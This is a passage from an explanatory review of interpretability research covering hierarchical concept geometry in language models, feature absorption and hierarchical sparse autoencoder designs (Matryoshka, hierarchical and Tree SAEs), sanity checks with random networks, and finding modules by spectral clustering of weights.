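The central prediction was the right angle. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Across the noun categories the cosine between a parent and the offset to its child was close to 0, and LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results. Without whitening the pattern disappeared. (A sparse autoencoder built around this geometry, in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), also yielded no meaningful features without whitening.)

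### Whether high dimension explains the right angles

The calculation in the three-dimensional example needs only three word vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. It doesn't depend on what the words mean, so every sum would come out the same if we replaced "dog", "robin" and "trout" with "toaster", "sandwich" and "kiwi" and invented a category for each.

In December 2024, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitened models are close to this situation regardless of what they have learned. Whitening pushes token vectors apart, and can make them all exactly orthogonal if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are still nearly orthogonal, with cosines typically about 0.02. A random point also almost never falls inside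 the polytope formed by a few others, so even arbitrary categories look like separate corners.

Golechha and colleagues ran the Chicago code on lists of emotions, categories of random objects and an untrained unembedding matrix, and got plots much like those for animals. They found the emotion result especially suspicious because words for joy should lie on the negative side of a sadness axis, but they clustered around zero.

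Kiho Park replied that the emotion plot had used vectors for sadness and for all emotions together, but none for joy. Park then estimated a joy vector from the same word lists. The cosine between the sadness vector and the offset from joy to sadness was 0.68, so the two were far from perpendicular. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a second version of the paper that added them.

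One baseline replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this result is almost guaranteed. If the child *c* and the random parent *r* have equal length and are at right angles, then *r* · (*c* − *r*) is −|*r*|<sup>2</sup>, and the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The baseline confirms that unrelated categories have nearly perpendicular vectors, which was the original objection.

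Another baseline shuffled the token vectors among the words. The right angles remained even though the vectors no longer matched the words' meanings, because the sets are nested. In the example, the animal vector (1, 1, 1) is the average of the three word vectors. Whenever word vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the average over the whole set is at right angles to the difference between that average and the average over part of the set.

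To break the nesting, Park and colleagues estimated every category from its own random 70% of words. If the sample for "animal" misses "dog", the estimate becomes (0, 1.5, 1.5), the offset to mammal becomes (3, −1.5, −1.5), and the cosine between the two is −0.58 instead of 0. In Gemma's shuffled vectors the cosine fell to about −0.2, which is large for 2,048 dimensions. With the real vectors it stayed near 0, because real animal words have enough in common that leaving some out barely changes their average.

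This last comparison is good evidence that high dimension and nested sets do not fully explain the results. The sibling categories of mammals and birds provide further evidence, since their vectors overlapped substantially in Gemma but were almost perpendicular after shuffling. But both results show only that related words have similar vectors, which is a weaker claim than that the model has a separate axis for "animal" that it can move along without changing anything else.

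The Chicago work covers only the final layer and single-token words. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers every layer of 25 vision models and 19 language models, and represents each concept by the average over its members. The cosine was about 0.72 between parent and child, about 0 between the parent and the offset from parent to child, and about −0.30 between sibling offsets. Averaging may account for part of this. If a parent is the average of *k* evenly spaced children, the cosine between sibling offsets is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.33 for four children.

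Averaging is a poorer explanation for their finding that separately trained models arrange concepts in similar ways. After a single rotation or reflection to align two language models, the offset between two concepts in one model had an average cosine of 0.91 with the same offset in the other. The average was 0.49 between vision and language models and near zero for untrained networks.

### How the arrangement could come from the training data

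If different models arrive at similar arrangements, their training data are an obvious possible cause. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews older explanations of this kind for the polytopes. Trained classifiers tend to place categories at the corners of a simplex in their final layer, and predicting the next token is a kind of classification.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives the taxonomy from how often words appear near each other. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur together. For a small taxonomy of organisms, the strength of this association at distance *d* in the tree was roughly 1.97 × *e*<sup>−1.235*d*</sup>, so each extra step weakened it by a factor of about 3.4.

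Older word-vector methods such as word2vec in effect compress a table of these associations. Nava and Wyart proved that if association depends only on distance in a balanced tree, and falls as distance grows, the main directions of variation in the resulting vectors follow the tree. Apart from directions that vary only with depth, the strongest direction corresponds to the broadest split. For the organisms, one direction separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma's unembedding.

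They then repeated the Chicago test on vectors computed only from the fitted association curve. They estimated each category from its own 70% of words and again found that the offsets were nearly perpendicular to their parents, but not when the parents were shuffled. These vectors have no animal axis designed for a model to use. The right angles in Gemma could therefore be an accident of word statistics, though a model might still use them. The proof covers word2vec, and nobody has extended it to transformer training.

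Mathematics provides a stricter test because its categories have exact definitions. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed vectors for 201 mathematical concepts by averaging a model's activations over texts about each one. The predicted right angle did not appear, even with the Chicago method of estimating vectors. The averaged vectors reflected how close two concepts are but not which one includes the other, and simple word counts from the texts captured closeness just as well.

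The models' activations nevertheless contained the missing information. A separate probe on the activations could identify whether an object was an instance of a structure, but the same probe failed on word counts. In this case, the average over texts was a poor way to find a hierarchy that the models represented.

Pairwise association is also a thin description of language, in which a document has a topic, its paragraphs have subtopics, and both influence each word. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained small transformers on artificial data with this kind of nesting:

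1. They drew a hidden theme for each sequence.
2. They divided the sequence into segments and gave each one a hidden subtheme, which the theme made more or less likely.
3. They drew most tokens in a segment from the subtheme alone, but the last token from theme and subtheme together. To predict it well, a model has to pool clues about the theme from several segments.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on data with similar surface statistics but no theme. Three well-known mechanisms were clearly stronger in the models trained on nested data: induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying what followed its earlier occurrence; function vectors, which summarise a task from a few examples; and the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network compensate when someone disables an earlier part. At larger scale, the mechanisms appeared in models trained on a nested artificial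 grammar and in OLMo-1B, which was trained on ordinary text, but not in a model trained on flat sequences.

These experiments support the broader claim that nested causes in data lead models to develop mechanisms for inferring those causes, but they did not measure the geometry of categories. The right angles seem to require much less than such mechanisms, since a table of word pairs is enough to produce them.

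### Recovering a parent from its child, and changing it

The structure affects a model's behaviour only if the model uses it. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested whether four language models use it in their middle layers, with multi-token names. Their hierarchies covered locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

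Given a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", a model turns its representation of Tokyo at an early layer into one of Japan at a later layer. Researchers measured how small changes to the early representation alter the later one, and averaged over many examples to get a linear map from child (Tokyo) to parent (Japan). They then ran this map backwards to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan", in the space where the children lie.

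They scored the directions on accuracy and causality. Accuracy is how often the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with the child's vector. Causality is how often an edit works. To move Paris to Germany, they subtracted "part of France" from the vector for Paris, added "part of Germany" at every layer, and counted a success if the model rated Germany above France. They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others, for example on Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents. They used only facts the model already got right.

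They compared a single map for everything with more specialised maps. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Separate maps for | Number of maps | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one global map) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Each depth | 3 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Each domain | 5 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Each domain and depth | 12 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Giving each domain its own map added only 0.06 to accuracy but 0.15 to causality. A map fitted on one domain could often identify parents in another, but edits based on it mostly failed. Some of the hierarchy can therefore be read in the same way across domains, but the directions that change the model's answers are largely specific to people, places or organisms. This is evidence against a single "more general" direction throughout the model.

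In the control tests, accuracy fell below 0.02 in all four models when the parent labels were shuffled, and random edits of the same size succeeded about once in 700 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B.

Even so, the researchers could not always change the relations they could read. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 0.80 but causality was 0.12. For research topics, causality never exceeded 0.19 in any model. The edits may have failed because the model doesn't rely on this information or because it relies on it in some other form, and the results don't show which.

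Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing an item's parent changes its higher ancestors correctly. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, its continent should change to Europe, but if the edit moves it to China, its continent should still be Asia. For locations, their edits to Llama 3.1 8B preserved the ancestors shared by the old and new parents 85% of the time. A cruder method scored slightly higher, probably because its edits had less effect.

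When the edit was supposed to change every level, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If the higher levels had changed only as a result of the country changing, they should not have changed more often than the country. More likely, the direction for "part of France" already contains much of the direction for "part of Europe". That would fit a geometry in which each child includes its parent, but it is not evidence that the model works out each level from the one below.

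### Trees that exist only in the prompt

Word statistics cannot explain how a model tracks its position in a tree it has never seen. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models small binary trees and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third. Because the nodes were numbered randomly, the models could not have learned from training text that, for example, node 7 was above node 3.

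They recorded the activations for each node in the model's final answer and reduced them to the ten directions with the most variation. With one probe, they looked for a projection *B* into at most five dimensions such that the straight-line distance |*Bx*<sub>*i*</sub> − *Bx*<sub>*j*</sub>| between two nodes matched the number of steps between them in the tree. With another, they looked for a single direction that tracked depth.

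In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the distance and depth probes did much better than versions trained on shuffled nodes, especially in the middle-to-late layers. They also fitted better when the model had answered correctly. Probes trained on trees with one or two levels below the root recovered distance in trees with three or four, but they recovered depth poorly, with correlations of only 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that this is because distance requires only a comparison between two nodes, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root.

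To test whether the model used this structure, the researchers removed the six dimensions that the two probes found at layer 31 and had the model answer again. Accuracy dropped about as much as when they removed the six directions that varied most across the model's whole chain of reasoning. It dropped further when they removed the six directions that varied most across the node tokens.

Those comparisons don't establish whether the tree structure itself was responsible. The probes were limited to the ten most variable directions, so removing six dimensions from that space also removes much of the information about the nodes, perhaps including which node is which. A better test would remove a different set of six dimensions from the same ten, or move a node to a different place in the tree and check whether the model's path changes to match.

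The signal was weaker on ordinary problems. For school mathematics questions, another language model judged how the steps of each solution depended on one another, and the distance probe's best correlation with this structure was below 0.3. Removing the probe's subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace of the same size. For a chat model, the drops were 34 and 6 points. On questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, 52% of the models' correct answers stayed correct after the probe's subspace was removed, compared with 73% for a random one, but the intervention also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

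## Sparse autoencoders that learn a hierarchy of features

The WordNet tests started from a hierarchy that people had written down. An SAE learns its dictionary from a model's activations alone, so it might reveal a hierarchy that nobody specified. But standard SAEs tend to lose or damage the general features at the top of the hierarchy. Since 2025, several groups have redesigned SAEs to preserve these features.

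### How large dictionaries lose general features

An entry in an SAE's dictionary may or may not match a feature the model uses, so researchers call the entries latents. For an activation vector *x*, the SAE's encoder sets the latents' activations, and its decoder adds up their directions in those amounts to get a reconstruction *x̂*. The traditional training loss is

|*x* − *x̂*|<sup>2</sup> + *λ*(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + …),

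where the *z*s are the latents' activations and *λ* sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Newer TopK SAEs keep only the *k* most active latents for each input, and BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number over a batch of inputs.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They thought this fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) were more worried. If "punctuation mark" splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer contains the general concept, which the model may well use.

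Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent seems intact. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S but inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed the information about the first letter. Removing this latent made the model much worse at naming that letter, but removing only what was left of it after subtracting the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

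A two-feature example shows why training favours this. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1). The token "snake" then has the activation vector (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1), because it also starts with S. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly:

| Dictionary | Direction of latent 1 | Direction of latent 2 | Activations for "snake" | Activations for "short" |
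|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the absorbed dictionary, the encoder for latent 1 subtracts the "short" coordinate from the "starts with S" coordinate, so the latent switches off for "short". The total activation for that token falls from 2 to 1. If 20% of tokens are like "snake" and 5% are "short", the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25, with no loss of accuracy. (Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Latent 2 would then need an activation of about 1.41, which is still less than 2.)

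Chanin and colleagues proved that partial absorption helps too. If *δ* runs from 0 for separate latents to 1 for full absorption, the average penalty is

*P*(general feature alone) + (2 − *δ*) × *P*(both features),

which falls steadily as *δ* rises. A weaker form appeared in their toy experiments even when the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

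A "deception" latent used as a detector could look reliable and still miss a kind of deception that has its own latent. The same problem affects reading weights. If "short" has its own latent, the connections of the "starts with S" latent would not show how the model handles that word.

Sparsity can also lead an autoencoder to merge independent features, which researchers call feature composition. Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for each picture, but if the autoencoder instead uses nine latents for combinations such as "red triangle", only one has to be active.

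### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues named their design the Matryoshka SAE, after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the early ones to reconstruct the input without help from the later ones. Their main SAE for Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents. During training it produced five reconstructions of every input, using the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The loss adds up the errors:

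*L* = |*x* − *x̂*<sub>2,048</sub>|<sup>2</sup> + |*x* − *x̂*<sub>6,144</sub>|<sup>2</sup> + … + |*x* − *x̂*<sub>65,536</sub>|<sup>2</sup>,

plus a small term that revives unused latents.

In the two-feature example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only latent 1. With separate latents, this dictionary reconstructs "short" as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. With absorption, latent 1 is inactive, so the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the squared error is 2. Absorption still lowers the total activation by 1, but it also adds 1 to the error. The error counts for far more because *λ* is usually small (0.00003 in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments).

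Bussmann and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In a standard SAE, parent latents switched off whenever one of their children was active, while in the Matryoshka SAE they stayed on. They found a similar result in a small language model trained on children's stories. As the standard SAEs got larger, a latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" and "Sue". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a female-names latent that still responded to both names, as well as a separate latent for each.

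The design orders latents from general to specific, but it doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Researchers have to infer this afterwards by checking which latents are active together.

### Sub-dictionaries for each general latent

The hierarchical SAE from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds these links into the network. Its designers, Muchane and colleagues at the University of Chicago, started from the group's geometric proposal, in which "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus an offset. The SAE processes an input in four steps:

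1. A top-level encoder computes the activations of the general latents and keeps the 32 largest.
2. For each of these 32, a matrix *V*<sub>*j*</sub> projects the input into a small space of its own, with four or eight dimensions.
3. A miniature SAE *S*<sub>*j*</sub> in that space picks one of 16 or 64 sublatents.
4. Another matrix *U*<sub>*j*</sub> maps the result back to full size, and the SAE adds it to the general latent's own contribution.

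If *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is the direction of general latent *j*, the reconstruction is

*x̂* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [*z*<sub>*j*</sub>*d*<sub>*j*</sub> + *U*<sub>*j*</sub>*S*<sub>*j*</sub>(*V*<sub>*j*</sub>*x*)],

where the sum covers only the 32 active latents. A "corgi" sublatent under "dog" can therefore never be active without "dog". Skipping the other sub-dictionaries also makes the SAE cheap to run for its size.

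The loss is

*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|<sup>2</sup> + 0.1|*x* − *x̂*<sub>top</sub>|<sup>2</sup> + 0.1*L*<sub>ortho</sub> + 0.001*L*<sub>sparse</sub>.

The second term uses a reconstruction from the general latents alone, so that these latents are meaningful themselves and don't only switch on sub-dictionaries. *L*<sub>ortho</sub> discourages general latents from duplicating each other, and *L*<sub>sparse</sub> penalises activations.

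Some of the resulting families look like taxonomies. For example, a "marriage" latent has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Other families are based on location, with "Stanford" under "Bay Area", or on sound, with the token "Pey" under a latent for words that sound like "pay".

### A tree inside one dictionary

The newest of the three designs was motivated by doubts about how researchers identify parent and child latents. The usual test is activation coverage, the share of a child's activations during which the parent is also active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairs with no common meaning can pass this test. One latent in the study was active on 20% of tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet it passed as the parent of many others. Another responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it was also faintly active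 on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those words counted as its child.

They therefore add a reconstruction condition. A linear probe trained to detect the child's concept gives a direction *c*, and the pair's score is

*S* = min(*c* · *d*<sub>child</sub>, *c* · *d*<sub>parent</sub>).

The score is high only if both latents point partly along *c*, and so both help reconstruct the concept. A high score isn't enough by itself either, since a latent for number prefixes, active on "Mon" and "Poly", scored higher as a parent for "Monday" than the time latent. Activation coverage is still needed to exclude parents that are too narrow.

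The Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four layers and gives each latent a parent in an earlier layer, or an imaginary root if it has none. If the parent is inactive, the SAE sets the child's activation to zero, which enforces coverage. The loss has the same form as the Matryoshka loss. For a tree with *n* layers, where *x̂*<sub>*t*</sub> is the contribution of layer *t*,

*L* = |*x* − *x̂*<sub>1</sub>|<sup>2</sup> + |*x* − (*x̂*<sub>1</sub> + *x̂*<sub>2</sub>)|<sup>2</sup> + … + |*x* − (*x̂*<sub>1</sub> + … + *x̂*<sub>*n*</sub>)|<sup>2</sup>,

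plus terms for unused latents. Because the parent must reconstruct the input before the child is added, training pushes the directions of both towards the child's concept.

The right parent for each child isn't known in advance, and a child under a rarely active parent may never learn anything, so training reassigns children to different parents. At intervals of several thousand steps, the procedure adds up each parent's reconstruction error over the inputs on which it was active. It then allocates places for children one at a time, each to the parent with the most error per child, counting the child being added. Suppose parents A, B and C have errors of 12, 6 and 3, and there are four places. A gets the first. A second place at A and a first place at B would both give 6 per child, so A and B get one each. The last place goes to A, where the error per child would be 4, compared with 3 at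 B or C. Only children that have been inactive for 10 million tokens are moved.

Halfway through training, the procedure moves any latents that are still inactive to the root, where they can activate freely. Cao and colleagues still report more dead latents than in other SAEs, and some pairs in the finished tree still violate the reconstruction condition.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Model and dictionary | Reconstruction | Absorption | Interpretability |
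|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; 65,536 latents, 40 active on average | 70% of variance, against 72% for BatchTopK | 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK | Similar to BatchTopK |
| Hierarchical | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20; several sizes, such as 16,000 general latents with 16 sublatents each | Better than TopK | Lower than TopK | As good as TopK or better, judged by inspection |
| Tree | GPT-2 small, layer 5; 24,576 latents, 32 to 80 active | Better than TopK and Matryoshka | Similar to Matryoshka, lower than TopK | Similar to Matryoshka |

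The absorption scores in the first row are the clearest result. The Matryoshka SAE also needed one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. An ablation links the absorption result to the nested losses. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss, the language model worked better with the SAE's reconstructions, but absorption got worse. Using five nested dictionaries made training about 50% slower. The design had no clear advantage on models trained only on chess or Othello.

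The hierarchical SAE's gain in reconstruction is harder to judge because each of its 32 active latents can also activate a sublatent, so it can use up to 64 directions per input where the TopK SAE uses 32. In a more informative test, the researchers compared the eight most active general latents at the end of an English sentence with those at the end of its French translation. On a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 16 (nothing in common), the difference was 8.4 for the hierarchical SAE and 9.8 for the standard one, so the hierarchical SAE's general latents depended somewhat less on the language.

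Only the Tree and Matryoshka designs have been compared directly. They did about equally well on most measures, but far more of the Tree SAE's parent-child pairs passed a test that combined coverage with the reconstruction condition. The Tree SAE's designers created that test, but their SAE also did better on it when they ignored the built-in tree and searched for pairs by co-activation. They also tested the matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which is also meant to capture hierarchy. It had the best reconstruction of the SAEs tested but more absorption than a plain TopK SAE, so accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE keeps its general features.

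All the absorption scores come from a spelling task. First letters are convenient to test because the right answers are known, but "words that start with S" is a very different kind of category from "animals". Although the scores show that these designs can keep a general latent intact, they don't establish that the designs recover a model's taxonomy.

### Whether there is one correct dictionary

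A hierarchical SAE arranges its latents in levels regardless of how the model organizes its features, because its loss or architecture requires it. The latents themselves depend on the researcher's choices, which is one reason to suspect that the levels are imposed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible features. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close match in an SAE half its size, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". The smaller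 SAE was therefore incomplete, and larger ones kept adding new latents.

A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, was trained on the decoder directions of the first to test whether the first SAE's latents are indivisible. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions by combining about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents", and explained 55% of the directions' variance. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

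Bussmann was a joint first author of both this paper and the Matryoshka paper, which replies to part of it. In the later paper, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions of a BatchTopK SAE but only 42% for a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents (36,864). Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting, absorption and composition come from a short-sighted training objective and are not basic limits of SAEs. The lower figure shows that the latents overlap less, but not that they are the model's own units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nested training does not guarantee the same latents across runs or sparsity levels.

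The Einstein example also fits poorly in a tree. Einstein is a scientist, a German and a famous person, and none of these categories contains the others, but a Tree SAE allows only one of them to be the parent. Bussmann and colleagues had the same problem when they drew trees of latents from SAEs of increasing size. Many latents had several plausible parents, and the researchers kept only the most similar one to make the picture readable, so at least in those cases the tree shape was their choice.

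Leask and colleagues doubt that training ever larger SAEs will produce a canonical set of features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. On that view, a hierarchy can be useful without being the only correct one.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A method that finds as much structure in an untrained network as in a trained one may be detecting something other than what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored latents by having a language model describe each one and testing how well the description predicted where the latent was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from the random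 copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. Training did make a difference that the scores did not reflect. Latents in later layers of the trained models were less tied to single tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while those in the random copies remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

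In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the model, fixing either the encoder or the decoder at random values and training the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on editing a model's knowledge through the latents, compared with 0.72. A third version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed above 0.8. A direction can satisfy this constraint and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, so the constraint is looser than it sounds, a problem the fully fixed versions don't have.

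Korznikov and colleagues included the Matryoshka SAE in their test on artificial data, which packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions and made some much rarer than others. The Matryoshka SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of the features, mostly common ones, while a plain TopK SAE recovered 43%. This looks very different from Bussmann and colleagues' toy experiment, which had only as many features as dimensions and therefore no superposition. But Korznikov and colleagues' features were independent, so their data had no hierarchy to find. Neither experiment tests the case that matters most for language models, a hierarchy in heavy superposition.

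The hierarchical SAE paper acknowledges Heap and colleagues' result and agrees that general interpretability scores can mislead, so it measures absorption and duplication across languages instead. It leaves open whether the SAE's remaining faults come from this design or from dictionary learning itself. A more direct check would be to train a hierarchical SAE on a random network and count the convincing parent-child pairs it produces.

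### General latents and the brain's language network

There is some evidence from neuroscience that the order from general to specific means something outside the SAE. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used brain scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences, and ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B and a Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000 latents. For each small patch of the brain, they fitted a regression that predicted its response from a few latents and from surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words were under the model.

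The Matryoshka latents predicted the responses about as well as the model's full activations did. In the brain's language network, the regressions relied mostly on the first 128 latents, which are the most general and make up 0.4% of the dictionary. These latents alone also predicted the responses better than later groups did. The most frequently chosen latents included one for scenes and locations, one for people involved in events, and one for emotions and relationships.

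General latents have an advantage in such a study because 200 sentences give few chances to learn what a rare latent predicts. The researchers ruled out the simplest version of this problem by checking that the later groups contained active latents. Some of the popular latents had little to do with meaning. Two tracked the number of tokens in a sentence, which is higher when the words are uncommon.

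Lepori and colleagues see a partial overlap between the features that organise language in the model and in the brain. Their result supports the division between general and specific latents. It doesn't test parent-child relations between latents, because the regressions used only each latent's place in the order and the Matryoshka SAE contains no such links.

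## Dividing a network into modules

Hierarchical SAEs arrange a network's features by how general they are. A network might also divide into modules, which are groups of units that connect more strongly to each other than to the rest of the network, or that are active together more often than with other units. If each module did a separate job, researchers could study the modules one at a time. Filan (2024) writes in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that some modularity of this kind seems necessary for understanding a network as a program with several steps.

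Researchers look for modules either by clustering the weights, which requires only the trained network, or by clustering neurons or features according to when they are active, which also requires a sample of inputs. A different sample could give different groups.

### Cutting a graph of the weights

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each nonzero weight between neurons in adjacent layers is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value.

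An example network has three layers of two neurons each: A1 and B1, A2 and B2, and A3 and B3. Each neuron in the first two layers connects with strength 4 to the neuron of the same letter in the next layer, and with strength 1 to the other neuron in that layer.

A good division cuts little edge strength compared with what each group has in total. If cut(*X*) is the strength of the edges leaving group *X*, and vol(*X*) is the sum of the edge strengths at each of its neurons, the normalised cut is

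n-cut = cut(*X*<sub>1</sub>)/vol(*X*<sub>1</sub>) + … + cut(*X*<sub>*k*</sub>)/vol(*X*<sub>*k*</sub>).

The edge strengths at A1 add up to 5, those at A2 to 10 and those at A3 to 5, so the A group has a volume of 20. The B group also has a volume of 20. Four edges of strength 1 run between the As and the Bs, so the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Dividing the network into {A1, B1, A2} and {B2, A3, B3} instead would cut edges with a total strength of 10, for an n-cut of 1.

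If we pick a group at random and then pick one of the edges at its neurons, with stronger edges more likely to be picked, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. For the A and B groups, this is 0.4/2, or 20%.

A real network has too many possible divisions to check, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good one approximately:

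1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix *A* and each neuron's total in a diagonal matrix *D*.
2. Find the *k* eigenvectors of *I* − *D*<sup>−1</sup>*A* with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix only rescales.) With *k* = 2 and the A neurons listed first, these are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0, and (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.4.
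3. Use each neuron's entries as its coordinates. The A neurons are all at (1, 1) and the B neurons at (1, −1).
4. Group nearby points with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

*Branch Specialization* used a similar calculation to map InceptionV1's first two layers, but this one can cover all of a network's hidden layers at once.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Any uneven set of weights allows some divisions that are better than others, so an n-cut means little without a comparison. Using 12 clusters, Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones and with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

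The first experiments used multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers, trained on small pictures of digits or clothes. Some were trained without regularisation and others with dropout, which disables random neurons during training. Each of these networks was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Penalties on large weights weakened or reversed the result, and small convolutional networks mostly failed the test. Each of six large ImageNet classifiers was more clusterable, as measured by a lower n-cut, than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

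The differences are reliable but small. Dividing each n-cut by 12 gives the approximate share of connection strength that leaves a cluster:

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Share leaving clusters | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network with dropout, 90% of weights pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |

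So most of the connection strength in the digit network still crosses the boundaries between clusters.

Tasks with separable parts seem to encourage clusters. Networks trained to add two different digits shown side by side had an n-cut of 8.46 after pruning, against 9.18 for shuffled copies. The gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04, when both digits were the same and the networks were trained only to identify the digit.

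But clusters also formed when the task had no meaningful parts. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than every shuffled copy. Clusterability therefore seems to come with learning, but it isn't good evidence that a network has split its task into parts a person would recognise.

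### Different graphs for the same function

The graph also changes when weights are rescaled in ways that don't affect what the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose we multiply A2's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 in the six-neuron network, and do the reverse to B2. The division into As and Bs still has an n-cut of 0.4, but the n-cut of the bad division, {A1, B1, A2} and {B2, A3, B3}, falls from 1 to about 0.02. Spectral clustering would now return the bad division, even though the network still computes exactly the same function.

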